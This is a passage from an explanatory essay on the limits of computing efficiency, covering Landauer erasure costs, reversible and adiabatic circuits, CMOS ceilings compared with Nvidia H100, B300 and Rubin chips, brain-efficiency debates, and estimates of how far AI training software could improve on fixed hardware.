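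Barros and colleagues then tried to erase the bit in less than the roughly 2 milliseconds the beam takes to pass its energy to the air. They trained a neural network on a simulation of the beam to find efficient ways of moving the valleys, and used the results in the real experiment. The old formula no longer holds at these speeds. Erasure squeezes the beam's possible positions into half the space, and without time to cool, the beam heats up. This raises the starting energy requirement from kT ln 2 to kT, but the requirement then grows more slowly with speed. They estimate that erasing the bit in half a millisecond takes at least about 3 kT, while the old formula would give about 9 kT. The learned procedures came fairly close to the new minimum.

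However, at the speeds where the simple procedure broke down completely, the learned procedures failed in 0.1% to 1% of attempts. Even at the lower rate, a switch running at 2 gigahertz would make two million errors a second.

Even smaller objects may allow fast erasure that uses little energy. Rocco Gaudenzi and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had achieved this in molecular magnets at 1 kelvin, where single spins respond very quickly. But the energy used for refrigeration would cancel the saving from the low temperature, as it would for any computer kept colder than its surroundings.

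By this formula, an ordinary processor would need a B of about 0.07 nanoseconds to erase a bit in one nanosecond using only 10% more energy than the limit. These experiments don't rule out such a low value, but none of them comes near it.

### How to compute without erasing

A reversible computer avoids the cost of erasure only if its gates never lose information.

An AND gate loses information whenever the machine keeps only its output. If its two inputs are random, they hold two bits of information, and the output, which is 1 only a quarter of the time, holds about 0.81 bits. Losing the other 1.19 bits dissipates at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature.

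The Toffoli gate does the same job without the loss. It has three inputs, A, B and C, and three outputs. A and B pass through unchanged, and C flips if A and B are both 1:

(A, B, C) → (A, B, C XOR (A AND B))

XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The third output is A AND B if C starts at 0, and the opposite, NAND, if C starts at 1. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates. Each combination of inputs gives a different output, and applying the gate a second time restores the original values.

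However, the gate leaves A and B behind. In a long program, these leftovers accumulate, as Landauer had worried, and erasing them would use as much energy as the program had saved. Bennett's solution was to store the answer, then run the program backwards to clear the intermediate results.

Suppose a machine has to find A AND B AND C, with three blank bits x, y and z that start at 0:

1. A Toffoli gate puts A AND B into x, and another puts x AND C into y, which now holds the answer.
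2. A reversible copying gate copies y into z.
3. The machine applies the two Toffoli gates again in reverse order, which returns y and then x to 0.

The machine ends with its original inputs, the answer in z and two blank bits it can reuse. This takes five gates instead of two. For a long program, the running time roughly doubles, and the machine must store every intermediate result until it runs backwards. A program with a billion steps might need a billion extra bits.

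Bennett later found a way for the machine to use less memory by running longer. It divides the program into segments, saves its state only at certain points, and recomputes the other states when it needs them. In one version, doubling the program's length triples the work but adds only one saved state. A program of 1,024 segments needs 11 saved states, but the machine runs 59,049 segments, about 58 times as many as an ordinary computer would.

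Copying the answer also uses up blank memory. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, show that a reversible machine could copy any amount of data into blank bits with as little heat as its designer likes. But a full account of the machine's energy use must include preparing those bits. A machine that runs for years will eventually have to erase old inputs and answers. The saving is still enormous if a trillion steps lead to an answer of a thousand bits, since clearing the intermediate results takes no energy.

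### Circuits that recover their energy

Reversible logic saves energy only if the hardware can recover the energy it puts into each operation, which ordinary chips don't do. A wire in a chip stores a 1 as electric charge. Charging a wire of capacitance C from a supply at a fixed voltage V loses ½CV² as heat, and draining the wire loses another ½CV².

Adiabatic circuits avoid most of this loss by raising the voltage gradually, so that the supply is never far ahead of the wire. If R is the resistance in the path and the ramp takes a time T much longer than RC, the loss is about

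(RC/T) × CV²

When the circuit lowers the voltage again, most of the charge flows back to the supply. If RC is 10 picoseconds, a one-nanosecond ramp loses a fiftieth as much energy as ordinary charging, and a 10-nanosecond ramp loses a five-hundredth.

To drain a wire smoothly, the supply has to start at the wire's present voltage, which depends on whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. Another part of the circuit must therefore still hold that bit or be able to recompute it, which Bennett's backward run makes possible. If the circuit has already discarded that information, it has to drain the wire abruptly and lose the energy.

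Slowing a circuit saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak current even when idle. The leakage loss per operation grows in proportion to T, while the charging loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The total is a/T + bT, where a and b are constants for charging and leakage, and it is smallest when T = √(a/b).

Running gates slowly also takes more hardware. Ignoring leakage, ten times as many gates running at a tenth of the speed would do the same amount of work with about a tenth of the power. Adiabatic computing therefore gets more computation from each joule partly by getting less from each kilogram. The best machine depends on whether energy or matter is scarcer, which bears on Filan's question about improvements "per atom of matter".

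Experiments on single elements confirm that operations can dissipate less energy than Landauer's limit of kT ln 2. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test in which charge moved slowly through a resistor and lost far less energy than the limit when the process erased no information. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* gives a figure of 0.01 kT for the energy dissipated by a reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT. That is about 1/70 of the limit and 1/3,000 of the bit's energy. But moving charge in one small element is much easier than coordinating billions of gates.

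Engineers have started to build larger circuits on these principles. Vaire Computing, a start-up that wants to make reversible chips with ordinary CMOS transistors, reported energy recovery on a test chip in 2025. Others have built adiabatic logic from superconductors, which have almost no resistance but have to stay very cold. Cooling takes so much energy that a superconducting circuit at 4.2 kelvin must be more than 70 times as efficient as a room-temperature one to save energy overall.

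None of these devices is a large, fast processor that computes near or below Landauer's limit. In such a processor, the total losses, including those in the power supply that raises and lowers the voltages, would matter more than the share of energy that the logic recovers. If the logic in an adiabatic chip recovers 90% of its energy, but the supply wastes an amount equal to 40% of what the logic handles, the chip uses half as much energy as an ordinary one, rather than a tenth. Even with a perfect supply, the logic would have to recover 99.9% of its energy to cut the chip's energy use a thousandfold.

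## How far current chips are from their limits

The 35,000-fold gap between a recent transistor's energy use and the Landauer minimum doesn't show how many more FLOP engineers could get from a joule. A single FLOP needs many transistors and the wires between them, and a reliable transistor must use more energy than the minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds up these energy requirements for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all digital chips, and estimates the highest efficiency such chips could reach.

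### The energy of one operation

Their model splits the energy of a FLOP into two parts, switching transistors and charging wires:

energy per FLOP = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

N is the number of transistors that switch during one FLOP, and Q is the heat from each switch. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, meaning how much charge it stores at a given voltage. L is the length of wire that the chip charges for each switch, and V is the supply voltage. The model assumes one wire per switch, which is why N appears in both parts. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range for the best chip that CMOS might ever allow, working with numbers only 4 bits long:

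| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Heat per switch (Q) | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| Switches per FLOP (N) | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (C) | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre |
| Wire length per switch (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The estimate of Q starts from the Landauer limit, given as 4 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin. That value is actually kT, without the factor of ln 2, but the error makes little difference because the estimate then adds one or two orders of magnitude for reliability and uses a wide range around earlier estimates. The 46 kT barrier of a reliable switch is 1.9 × 10^-19 joules, close to the middle of that range.

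To estimate N, they count the transistors in a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. It has 16 AND gates and 12 small adding circuits, or 368 transistors in all. Their minimum of 30 assumes a tighter design with 300 transistors, only a tenth of which switch in a typical cycle. Their maximum of 3,000 assumes ten times as many transistors, to allow for control and reliability, with all of them switching.

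Real chips have overheads of this size. Nvidia's H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit FLOP it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times the roughly 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

Wires are harder to improve than transistors. Their capacitance per metre has stayed about the same since at least 2007. Making a wire thinner raises its resistance faster than it lowers its capacitance, which slows the signal. A better insulator could reduce capacitance about fourfold at most, and the best insulators tend to be too brittle for chip manufacturing. Spacing the wires further apart would also reduce capacitance, but light travels only 16 centimetres during one cycle of the H100's clock, which limits how far a chip can spread out. Ho and colleagues take a tenfold reduction in capacitance as the optimistic case.

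Ho and colleagues estimate wire length from the H100's power. The chip draws 700 watts and completes 1.83 billion cycles a second, so it uses 3.8 × 10^-7 joules per cycle. If a tenth of its 80 billion transistors switch in each cycle, and charging wires takes all the energy, each switching transistor charges about 240 nanometres of wire, five times the spacing between neighbouring gates. They apply the same ratio to future transistors with gate spacings from 38 nanometres, which an industry roadmap projects for 2037, down to 2.5 nanometres.

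Voltage matters most, because the energy depends on its square. Present chips use about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but it would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved. Circuit studies find that total energy is lowest at about 0.2 volts. Below that, circuits slow down and leak more charge during each operation.

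Leakage itself doesn't appear in the formula. A chip the size of the H100 could leak 520 watts with older, flat transistors, but the fin-shaped transistors that replaced them cut this to about a hundredth of a watt. Ho and colleagues therefore treat leakage as negligible unless the voltage becomes very low.

### The ceiling for CMOS

Ho and colleagues then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from each range and calculates the result. They treated each order of magnitude within a range as equally likely, and correlated the quantities to varying degrees to avoid understating the uncertainty. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule. The standard deviation was about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

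Putting the middle of each range into the formula gives 5.2 × 10^-17 joules for switching and 5.5 × 10^-17 for wires, so the two contribute about equally. The total corresponds to about 9 × 10^15 FLOP/J, twice the simulated mean. The simulated mean is lower largely because an unfavorable draw for either transistors or wires is enough to make the whole operation use a lot of energy.

To compare this ceiling with the H100, Ho and colleagues converted it from 4-bit to 16-bit operations. Multiplying two 4-digit numbers by hand takes 16 single-digit multiplications, and multiplying two 16-digit numbers takes 256. A simple multiplier circuit grows in the same way with the number of bits, so they divided the ceiling by 16, which gives 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit FLOP per joule. This is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. They conclude there is a 50% chance that improvement will stop at or before that point.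 One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

In the model, a gain of this size would have to come from shorter wires, lower voltage and lower capacitance. Going from today's values to the middle of each range would shorten the wire per switch about fivefold, while lower voltage would cut the energy eightfold and lower capacitance would cut it threefold. Together, these changes would make wires about 130 times as efficient. The industry roadmap projects much smaller improvements by 2037, with gate spacing falling from 48 to 38 nanometres, voltage falling to 0.6 volts and capacitance staying the same. Together, these would reduce the wire energy per switch by a factor of only 1.7.

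The estimate covers chips that compute digitally with electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose the energy used in each switching operation. It excludes reversible circuits, analogue chips, optical wiring, carbon nanotubes and machines that compute inside their memory. It is therefore an upper limit for one technology, and a different one could exceed it.

But the estimate may be too generous for CMOS itself, because it counts only the wires within the arithmetic unit. Reading one bit from a current chip's main memory takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80 picojoules, more than a hundred times what the H100 uses for a 16-bit FLOP. Chips make up for this by using each number they fetch many times, and a task that doesn't allow this will fall well short of the ceiling.

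The ceiling on energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity, while the chip itself costs $30,000, so hardware is currently the larger expense. If chips were free and reached the CMOS ceiling, a dollar of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would buy about 10^22 16-bit FLOP, roughly 2,000 times as many as a dollar now buys with an H100 running at full speed.

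Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites a more optimistic estimate by Ajeya Cotra, who argued in 2020 that the price of computing would level off only after falling by a factor of about a million. A drop that large would require cheaper electricity, lower-precision arithmetic or a better chip technology than CMOS.

### Blackwell and Rubin

The H100 came out in 2022. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) report that Nvidia's top chip of 2025, the Blackwell Ultra B300, performs 14,000 trillion 4-bit FLOP per second, or 4,500 trillion at 8 bits. They infer from the specifications of an eight-chip system that each chip uses 1,100 watts. That works out to 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP/J at 4 bits and 4.1 × 10^12 at 8 bits. Throughput usually halves when the length of the numbers doubles, so the B300 should reach about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/J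 at 16 bits.

How much room this leaves depends on which precision is used for the comparison:

| Precision | B300, FLOP/J | CMOS ceiling, FLOP/J | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.0 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | about 140-fold |
| 8-bit | 4.1 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | about 290-fold |
| 4-bit | 1.3 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | about 370-fold |

At 4 bits, the B300 seems further from the ceiling than the older H100 was, because Ho and colleagues assume that shortening numbers from 16 to 4 bits should raise efficiency 16-fold, while the B300's efficiency rises only about sixfold. Some of its circuitry also has to handle longer formats, and control logic and data movement don't shrink as quickly as multipliers do. Chips that do only 4-bit arithmetic could therefore close part of the gap in the 4-bit row.

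Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, narrows the gap only a little. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that each Rubin chip would perform 35,000 trillion 4-bit FLOP per second in training and up to 50,000 trillion when running finished models. Press reports put each chip's power between 1,800 and 2,300 watts. At the training rate, that works out to 1.5 to 1.9 × 10^13 FLOP/J, so the ceiling is still 240 to 310 times higher.

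The improvement in efficiency at 16 bits is probably smaller. Rubin's manufacturing process fits about 1.4 times as many transistors per square millimetre as Blackwell's, and its clock might run 1.4 times as fast, so its 16-bit throughput should roughly double. But it would also use 1.6 to 2.1 times as much power, so its 16-bit efficiency could be anything from slightly lower than the B300's to a fifth higher.

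### How much of the progress came from shorter numbers

The energy efficiency of electronic computers has risen since the first ones were built. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that computations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, a trend known as Koomey's law. Koomey later found that the doubling time after 2000 was 2.7 years. Epoch AI's figure of 40% annual improvement for leading AI chips is equivalent to a doubling about every two years.

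Del Sozzo and colleagues find faster progress. Among Nvidia's best data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025, 16-bit performance per watt grew by 55% a year, doubling every 1.57 years. But chips before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit performance for those years. The growth rate therefore includes gains from switching to shorter numbers and from Tensor Cores, units introduced in 2017 that perform many of a matrix calculation's multiplications and additions at once. They estimate that these two changes together raised performance roughly tenfold. Without that gain, growth over the 18 years would have averaged about 37% a year, close to Epoch AI's figure.

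Comparing chips at the same precision, and only since Tensor Cores arrived, gives an even slower trend. Nvidia's data sheets provide the figures for the three older chips here:

| Chip | Year | 16-bit FLOP per second | Watts | FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 1.25 × 10^14 | 300 | 4.2 × 10^11 |
| A100 | 2020 | 3.12 × 10^14 | 400 | 7.8 × 10^11 |
| H100 | 2022 | 9.89 × 10^14 | 700 | 1.4 × 10^12 |
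| B300 | 2025 | about 2.25 × 10^15 | 1,100 | 2.0 × 10^12 |

At fixed precision, chip efficiency rose almost fivefold in eight years, or 22% a year. Between the H100 and the B300, it rose by only 13% a year. This trend is based on only four chips, and the 13% figure would change noticeably if the B300 drew 1,300 watts instead of 1,100. Still, progress at fixed precision has been slower than it appears from the headline figures.

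Over the same three years, efficiency at each chip's shortest floating-point format rose 4.5-fold, from the H100 at 8 bits to the B300 at 4 bits. The shorter format contributed a factor of about 3.1, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 1.45.

Gains from shorter numbers can't continue for long. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two, so at most two more halvings remain. Each halving also makes the arithmetic less precise. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular description of how fast Nvidia's chips improve, for mixing precisions from 16 bits down to 4, which they say makes progress look almost twice as fast as it is.

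### From erasures to FLOP

The CMOS ceiling applies to only one technology, so Davidson and colleagues also estimate how many FLOP per joule the Landauer limit would allow. An 8-bit FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so they count 8 erased bits and round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, this gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above their figure of 10^13 for present chips.

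The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that each multiplication erases only 10 bits. In an ordinary circuit, each new calculation overwrites the output of every gate. An 8-bit multiplier with the same layout as the 4-bit one above has about 320 gates, so it could erase about 320 bits per multiplication. To erase only 10, it would need a good deal of reversible logic, but Davidson and colleagues present 3 × 10^19 as a limit for non-reversible computing.

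The conclusion depends on the number of erasures as follows:

| Bits erased per FLOP | Limit, FLOP/J | Orders of magnitude above 10^13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^20 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10^19 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 × 10^18 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^17 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^16 | 3.5 |

A tenfold error therefore changes the answer by only one order of magnitude, so even this rough estimate is useful. With 320 erasures, five orders of magnitude would remain. The starting point is also a little high for an 8-bit comparison, because the B300 gets 4.1 × 10^12 FLOP/J at that precision. Using that value would add 0.4 to every figure in the last column.

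The Landauer figure is about 25,000 times higher than the CMOS ceiling at 8 bits. Most of the difference comes from two assumptions. The CMOS model assumes about 1,200 switches for an 8-bit FLOP, while Davidson and colleagues count 10 erasures, and it assumes that each switch uses about 60 times the Landauer minimum to work reliably. Wires and the spread of the simulation account for the remaining factor of about four. To exceed the CMOS ceiling, an engineer would have to change at least one of these.

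### Is the brain already near the limit?

The brain uses about 20 watts. Nobody knows how many FLOP per second would match its activity, but in his 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith judges that 10^15 is more likely than not enough to perform the same tasks. His main range is 10^13 to 10^17. Dividing by 20 watts gives about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J, with a range from 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15.

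On the central estimate of the brain's efficiency, the brain is four times as efficient as the B300 at 4 bits and 25 times as efficient at 16 bits. On the lowest estimate, the B300 is already more efficient than the brain. On the highest, the brain is about as efficient as the best CMOS chip that Ho and colleagues think likely. The uncertainty about the brain's efficiency is therefore larger than the improvement in AI chips since 2017.

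Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computing on the forum LessWrong, argues that the brain is already close to the practical physical limit for a computer that erases information. If he is right, AI hardware can't become vastly more efficient than people. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that the brain is around six orders of magnitude short of the thermodynamic limit. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* rejects the scenario in which an AI goes from matching one person to matching a whole civilisation within days or hours.

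A simple calculation seems to support Yudkowsky. If the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, perform 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts, each operation uses 2 × 10^-14 joules, almost seven million times the Landauer minimum at body temperature.

Cannell's reply, developed in a 2022 post on brain efficiency, is roughly that the Landauer minimum for one bit is the wrong standard. A reliable bit needs about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), more than 50 times the minimum. A synapse also does more than flip a bit. It scales an incoming signal by its own strength, in analogue form, by letting through a number of charged particles.

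The number of particles carrying a signal varies at random by about its square root, so distinguishing 256 levels of signal takes around 256², or 65,000, particles. At one electronvolt each, they use 10^-14 joules, half the energy the brain has available per operation. Sending signals between neurons also takes energy, so the brain has little room to use less.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed precision. If a synapse distinguishes only 16 levels, it needs 256 particles and 4 × 10^-17 joules, and the brain uses about 500 times as much energy as necessary. Ho and colleagues chose 4-bit numbers for their model partly because existing estimates of the brain's precision are about that low.

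A LessWrong user called DaemonicSigil replied to Cannell that the brain isn't close to the thermodynamic limits on computation. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing information but not for analogue multiplication or for sending a signal a given distance, so the energy those need depends on the device. A digital circuit represents 256 levels with 8 bits instead of 65,000 particles, and at the CMOS ceiling it would perform an 8-bit FLOP with about 9 × 10^-16 joules, a twentieth of what the brain uses per operation. Optical fibres carry signals over long distances with far smaller losses than nerve fibres or thin copper wires.

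Cannell's calculation is a good argument that neurons are efficient for devices that compute by moving particles through membranes, but a weaker argument that no machine could do the same work with less energy. If none could, the first premise of the argument that AI progress must end would still be true, and the end would be much closer.

### Have chips stopped improving?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that AI hardware has nearly reached its limits. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues against the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do everything people can, including physical work. On hardware, he argues that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but the numbers still have to travel from memory to where the arithmetic happens, so memory takes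 up a growing share of the chip and of the effort.

Dettmers says that graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most AI, reached their best performance per unit of cost around 2018. He says manufacturers have since added features that can each be added only once: 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores, faster memory, better units for moving data, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He has some authority on 8-bit and 4-bit numbers because his research identified the low-precision formats that work best, and he says chip makers have adopted its findings. He argues that any further change will either gain speed by using more memory or save memory by losing speed.

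Dettmers expects improvements in connecting chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also thinks that linear progress in AI requires exponential growth in resources. Exponential improvements in GPUs used to provide that growth, but now developers have to pay for it themselves. He therefore expected scaling to continue for "maybe one, maybe two more years".

He adds that human brains have reached a physical limit too, because a pregnant woman couldn't take in enough energy to support a larger brain. But that is a limit on food and digestion, and it doesn't affect how much computation can be done per joule.

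Dan Fu, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, who also leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, answered a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his reply. Large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic, and finished models often use less than 10% when answering users. Better software and training with 4-bit numbers could therefore yield about a tenfold gain without new chips. Fu also calls current models a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older hardware and the effect of clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest chips had yet to appear.

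Dettmers and Fu don't disagree about physics as much as their titles suggest. In their debate on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers talked about hardware limits and Fu about unused performance in existing hardware. Fu's gains can also happen only once. A chip that runs at 20% of its peak can improve at most fivefold. If 4-bit training triples the peak, as the B300's figures suggest, the combined gain is fifteenfold. That is valuable, and large enough to hide several years of slow chip improvement, but it is far short of the 140- to 370-fold gap between the B300 and the CMOS ceiling.

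Dettmers is largely right that shorter numbers have driven recent GPU gains, and Rubin probably continues the pattern, with a clear improvement at 4 bits and little at 16. But energy efficiency at a fixed precision rose almost fivefold from 2017 to 2025, so GPUs had not reached their limit in that respect by 2018.

His claim about cost is harder to settle. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit performance per dollar rose by 41% a year across all of Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. That average doesn't isolate the years since 2018, and it includes gains from several features he regards as one-off.

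The long-term record on memory supports Dettmers. In the same study, the best chips' 16-bit performance grew 30% a year faster than the speed at which they could read their memory. Rubin departs from this trend. Nvidia gives its memory speed as 22 terabytes per second, 2.75 times the B300's 8, while 4-bit training performance rose by a factor of 2.5. This doesn't contradict Dettmers, who had named better memory as one of the few improvements still to come, along with advanced packaging. But it means that chips can still become considerably more useful without large gains in the efficiency of their arithmetic.

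His forecasts for rack design and scaling run to the end of 2027, so 2026 hardware isn't enough to judge them. AI models have kept improving quickly in 2026, and the plateau he suspected hasn't appeared so far. This is consistent with Fu's prediction about newer hardware, but better software on the same hardware could also explain it, and chip specifications aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

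## How far AI software could improve on fixed hardware

Better software can get more out of the same chip. Some of the gain comes from keeping the chip busy, as in Fu's proposals, and this gain ends when the chip runs at its peak. A better learning algorithm can go further because it gets more capability out of every FLOP, and chip data sheets don't give a maximum for capability per FLOP.

### Why a best program must exist

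Eth and Davidson argue that fixed hardware must have a best program because only a finite number of programs can fit in its memory. Every program a computer runs has to fit there along with the data it works on. Ten bits of memory can hold 2^10, or 1,024, different patterns. A gigabyte has eight billion bits, so it can hold 2^8,000,000,000 patterns, a number with about 2.4 billion digits.

On a task with a numerical score and a time limit, such as answering as many exam questions as possible in an hour, each program on the list earns some average score, and one of those scores must be the highest. Each such task has its own maximum, though the best program for one task may not be the best for another.

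The argument doesn't show where the maximum is. It applies equally to a data centre and to a pocket calculator, whose best program will never match a human expert. Testing every program to find the maximum would take too long. A machine that tested 10^50 programs a second for the age of the universe would get through about 4 × 10^67, only enough to cover every program 28 bytes long.

Eth and Davidson add that other limits may exist well below this one. Still, there are reasons to expect that AI could go well beyond human ability. Humans are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible, and people vary widely in ability. It would therefore be surprising if humans were close to the limit, but this doesn't give us an estimate of how far above human ability the limit is.

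### From the brain to a number

In an August 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden start from the first AI able to do all the work of AI research without people. They try to estimate how much more efficiently it could be trained on the same hardware.

They start with the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime of learning, or 30 years at 10^15 FLOP per second. In what they call a "very toy calculation", they suppose that the first research AI takes 10^28 FLOP to train and then matches a human expert's output per FLOP when it runs. Its training would be 10,000 times less efficient than a person's, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). They widen this to between 2 and 6 OOMs because both numbers are uncertain.

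That range may be too narrow, because it doesn't allow for any error in the 10^28 figure. Moving from the low end to the high end of Carlsmith's main range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, already shrinks the gap from 6 OOMs to 2.

The brain isn't the best possible learner, so Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on it:

| Source of improvement | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
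| More data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |

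The low ends add up to 4 OOMs and the high ends to 14. Davidson and Houlden consider 14 extremely high and suspect they counted some gains twice, so they reduce the upper end to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs between the research AI and the brain gives their total of 6 to 16.

The largest item on the list is also the only one that comes from a formula. In 2022 DeepMind published a study of how to train language models, known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. It describes a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, as

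loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the number of pieces of text it trains on, and E, A and B are constants. A model does badly if either N or D is too small. For the best use of computation, D should be about 20 times N.

The brain is far from the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters. It has perhaps 10^14 synapses, which are roughly equivalent to parameters, but if it takes in one data point a second, it sees only about 10^9 in 30 years. A person would have to learn for 63 million years to reach the ratio. With the constants in the DeepMind paper, a much smaller network of about 250 million parameters could reach the same loss with somewhat more data, about 8 billion points. This would take between 4 and 5 OOMs less computation. The figure in Forethought's appendix is 4.5.

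There are good reasons to doubt this number. If it were right, something that learns as the brain does could match a person after only 3 × 10^19 FLOP of training. GPT-2, which often wrote incoherently, took about 60 times as much. The number also depends on the guess of one data point a second. At 1,000 a second, the same formula gives a saving of about 200-fold, or 2.3 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden also acknowledge that nobody has shown that a formula fitted to language models applies to brains.

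The other two items about data are easier to picture. A human expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day on relevant study, and the average over a lifetime is much lower because it includes time spent on subjects like poetry and history. Even during relevant study, the expert rarely has the best possible explanation of the subject. But these two gains overlap, since part of designing a good curriculum is leaving out what the student doesn't need.

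Three of the remaining items concern the brain's design: its signals travel slowly, it can't use the same learned connection in several places at once, as most AI models do, and each synapse adjusts using only what is happening nearby, while AI training can adjust every parameter based on the final error. Evolution also searches blindly and gets stuck with poor designs, such as the giraffe's nerve that runs down its neck and back up to end close to where it started. But AI chips have constraints too, such as slow access to memory, and evolution could adapt the brain's hardware and learning algorithm to each other, which nobody can do when the hardware is fixed.

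Coordination fits the list least well. Copies of an AI could share their internal states directly instead of talking, which might help a team of them achieve more, but it wouldn't make any one copy learn more from each FLOP.

### What 16 orders of magnitude would mean

Davidson and Houlden use these figures to describe how far capability could rise with the same amount of computation. With 10^28 FLOP, the best possible software would produce an AI as capable as the original software could have produced with 10^44. The figures don't mean that the original AI could be trained with 16 OOMs less computation. That would be 10^12 FLOP, which an H100 performs in about a thousandth of a second, and nobody thinks that a single chip could train an AI researcher in that time.

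Nobody knows what such an AI could do. The comparison assumes that capability would keep rising with computation across a range trillions of times wider than anyone has tested. The calculation about the undertrained brain also estimates how much less computation would give the same performance, but the total includes this saving as a gain in capability, and the two need not be equal.

Efficiency gains in training don't carry over fully to running a model either, and the cost of running a model matters when people decide whether to replace it. Eth and Davidson explain why with the Chinchilla result. If a new method lets developers make a model 10 times smaller with no loss of quality, each answer takes a tenth of the computation. Training takes a hundredth, because the smaller model also needs only a tenth as much data. If every improvement were of this kind, a gain of 12 OOMs in training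 efficiency would mean a gain of 6 OOMs in running efficiency. Other methods, such as storing a finished model's parameters with fewer bits, improve only running efficiency, so that gain could be larger.

### Guesswork in the upper range

Davidson and Houlden write that the steps beyond human learning involve "a fair amount of guesswork" and are a "massive remaining uncertainty". In their limitations section, they call the distance to the limit the assumption that most deserves suspicion.

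In an online discussion of the paper, one reader asked why fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm should yield a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million times, since known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. Davidson conceded that this item covers all other possible improvements and that its estimate has especially little support. He had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the size of each gain and then had others review the guesses. He still thought the list contained some information, because the exercise could have found no large improvements but found several.

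Another reader thought the upper end was less extreme than the authors did, because the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas these gains would start from the level of the brain.

The criticism of the upper end seems right. Reducing 14 to 10 was a matter of judgement, and another person could have chosen 8 or stayed at 14. The lower end is also uncertain, because it depends on all seven gains being real. If four of the threefold gains turned out to provide no improvement, it would fall from 4 OOMs to 2.

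The step up to the brain's level has better support, because brains already learn that well with whatever amount of computation they perform. The least certain part is converting that amount into FLOP.

Past progress makes a gain of 16 orders of magnitude look large. According to Forethought, Epoch AI found that the training efficiency for GPT-2's level of performance rose by 2 orders of magnitude in three years, and reported no examples of much larger gains. But these are savings in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, which we would expect to hit a limit early, so they don't rule out large gains in how capable AI could become with the same compute.

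### The estimate that assumed a GPT-6

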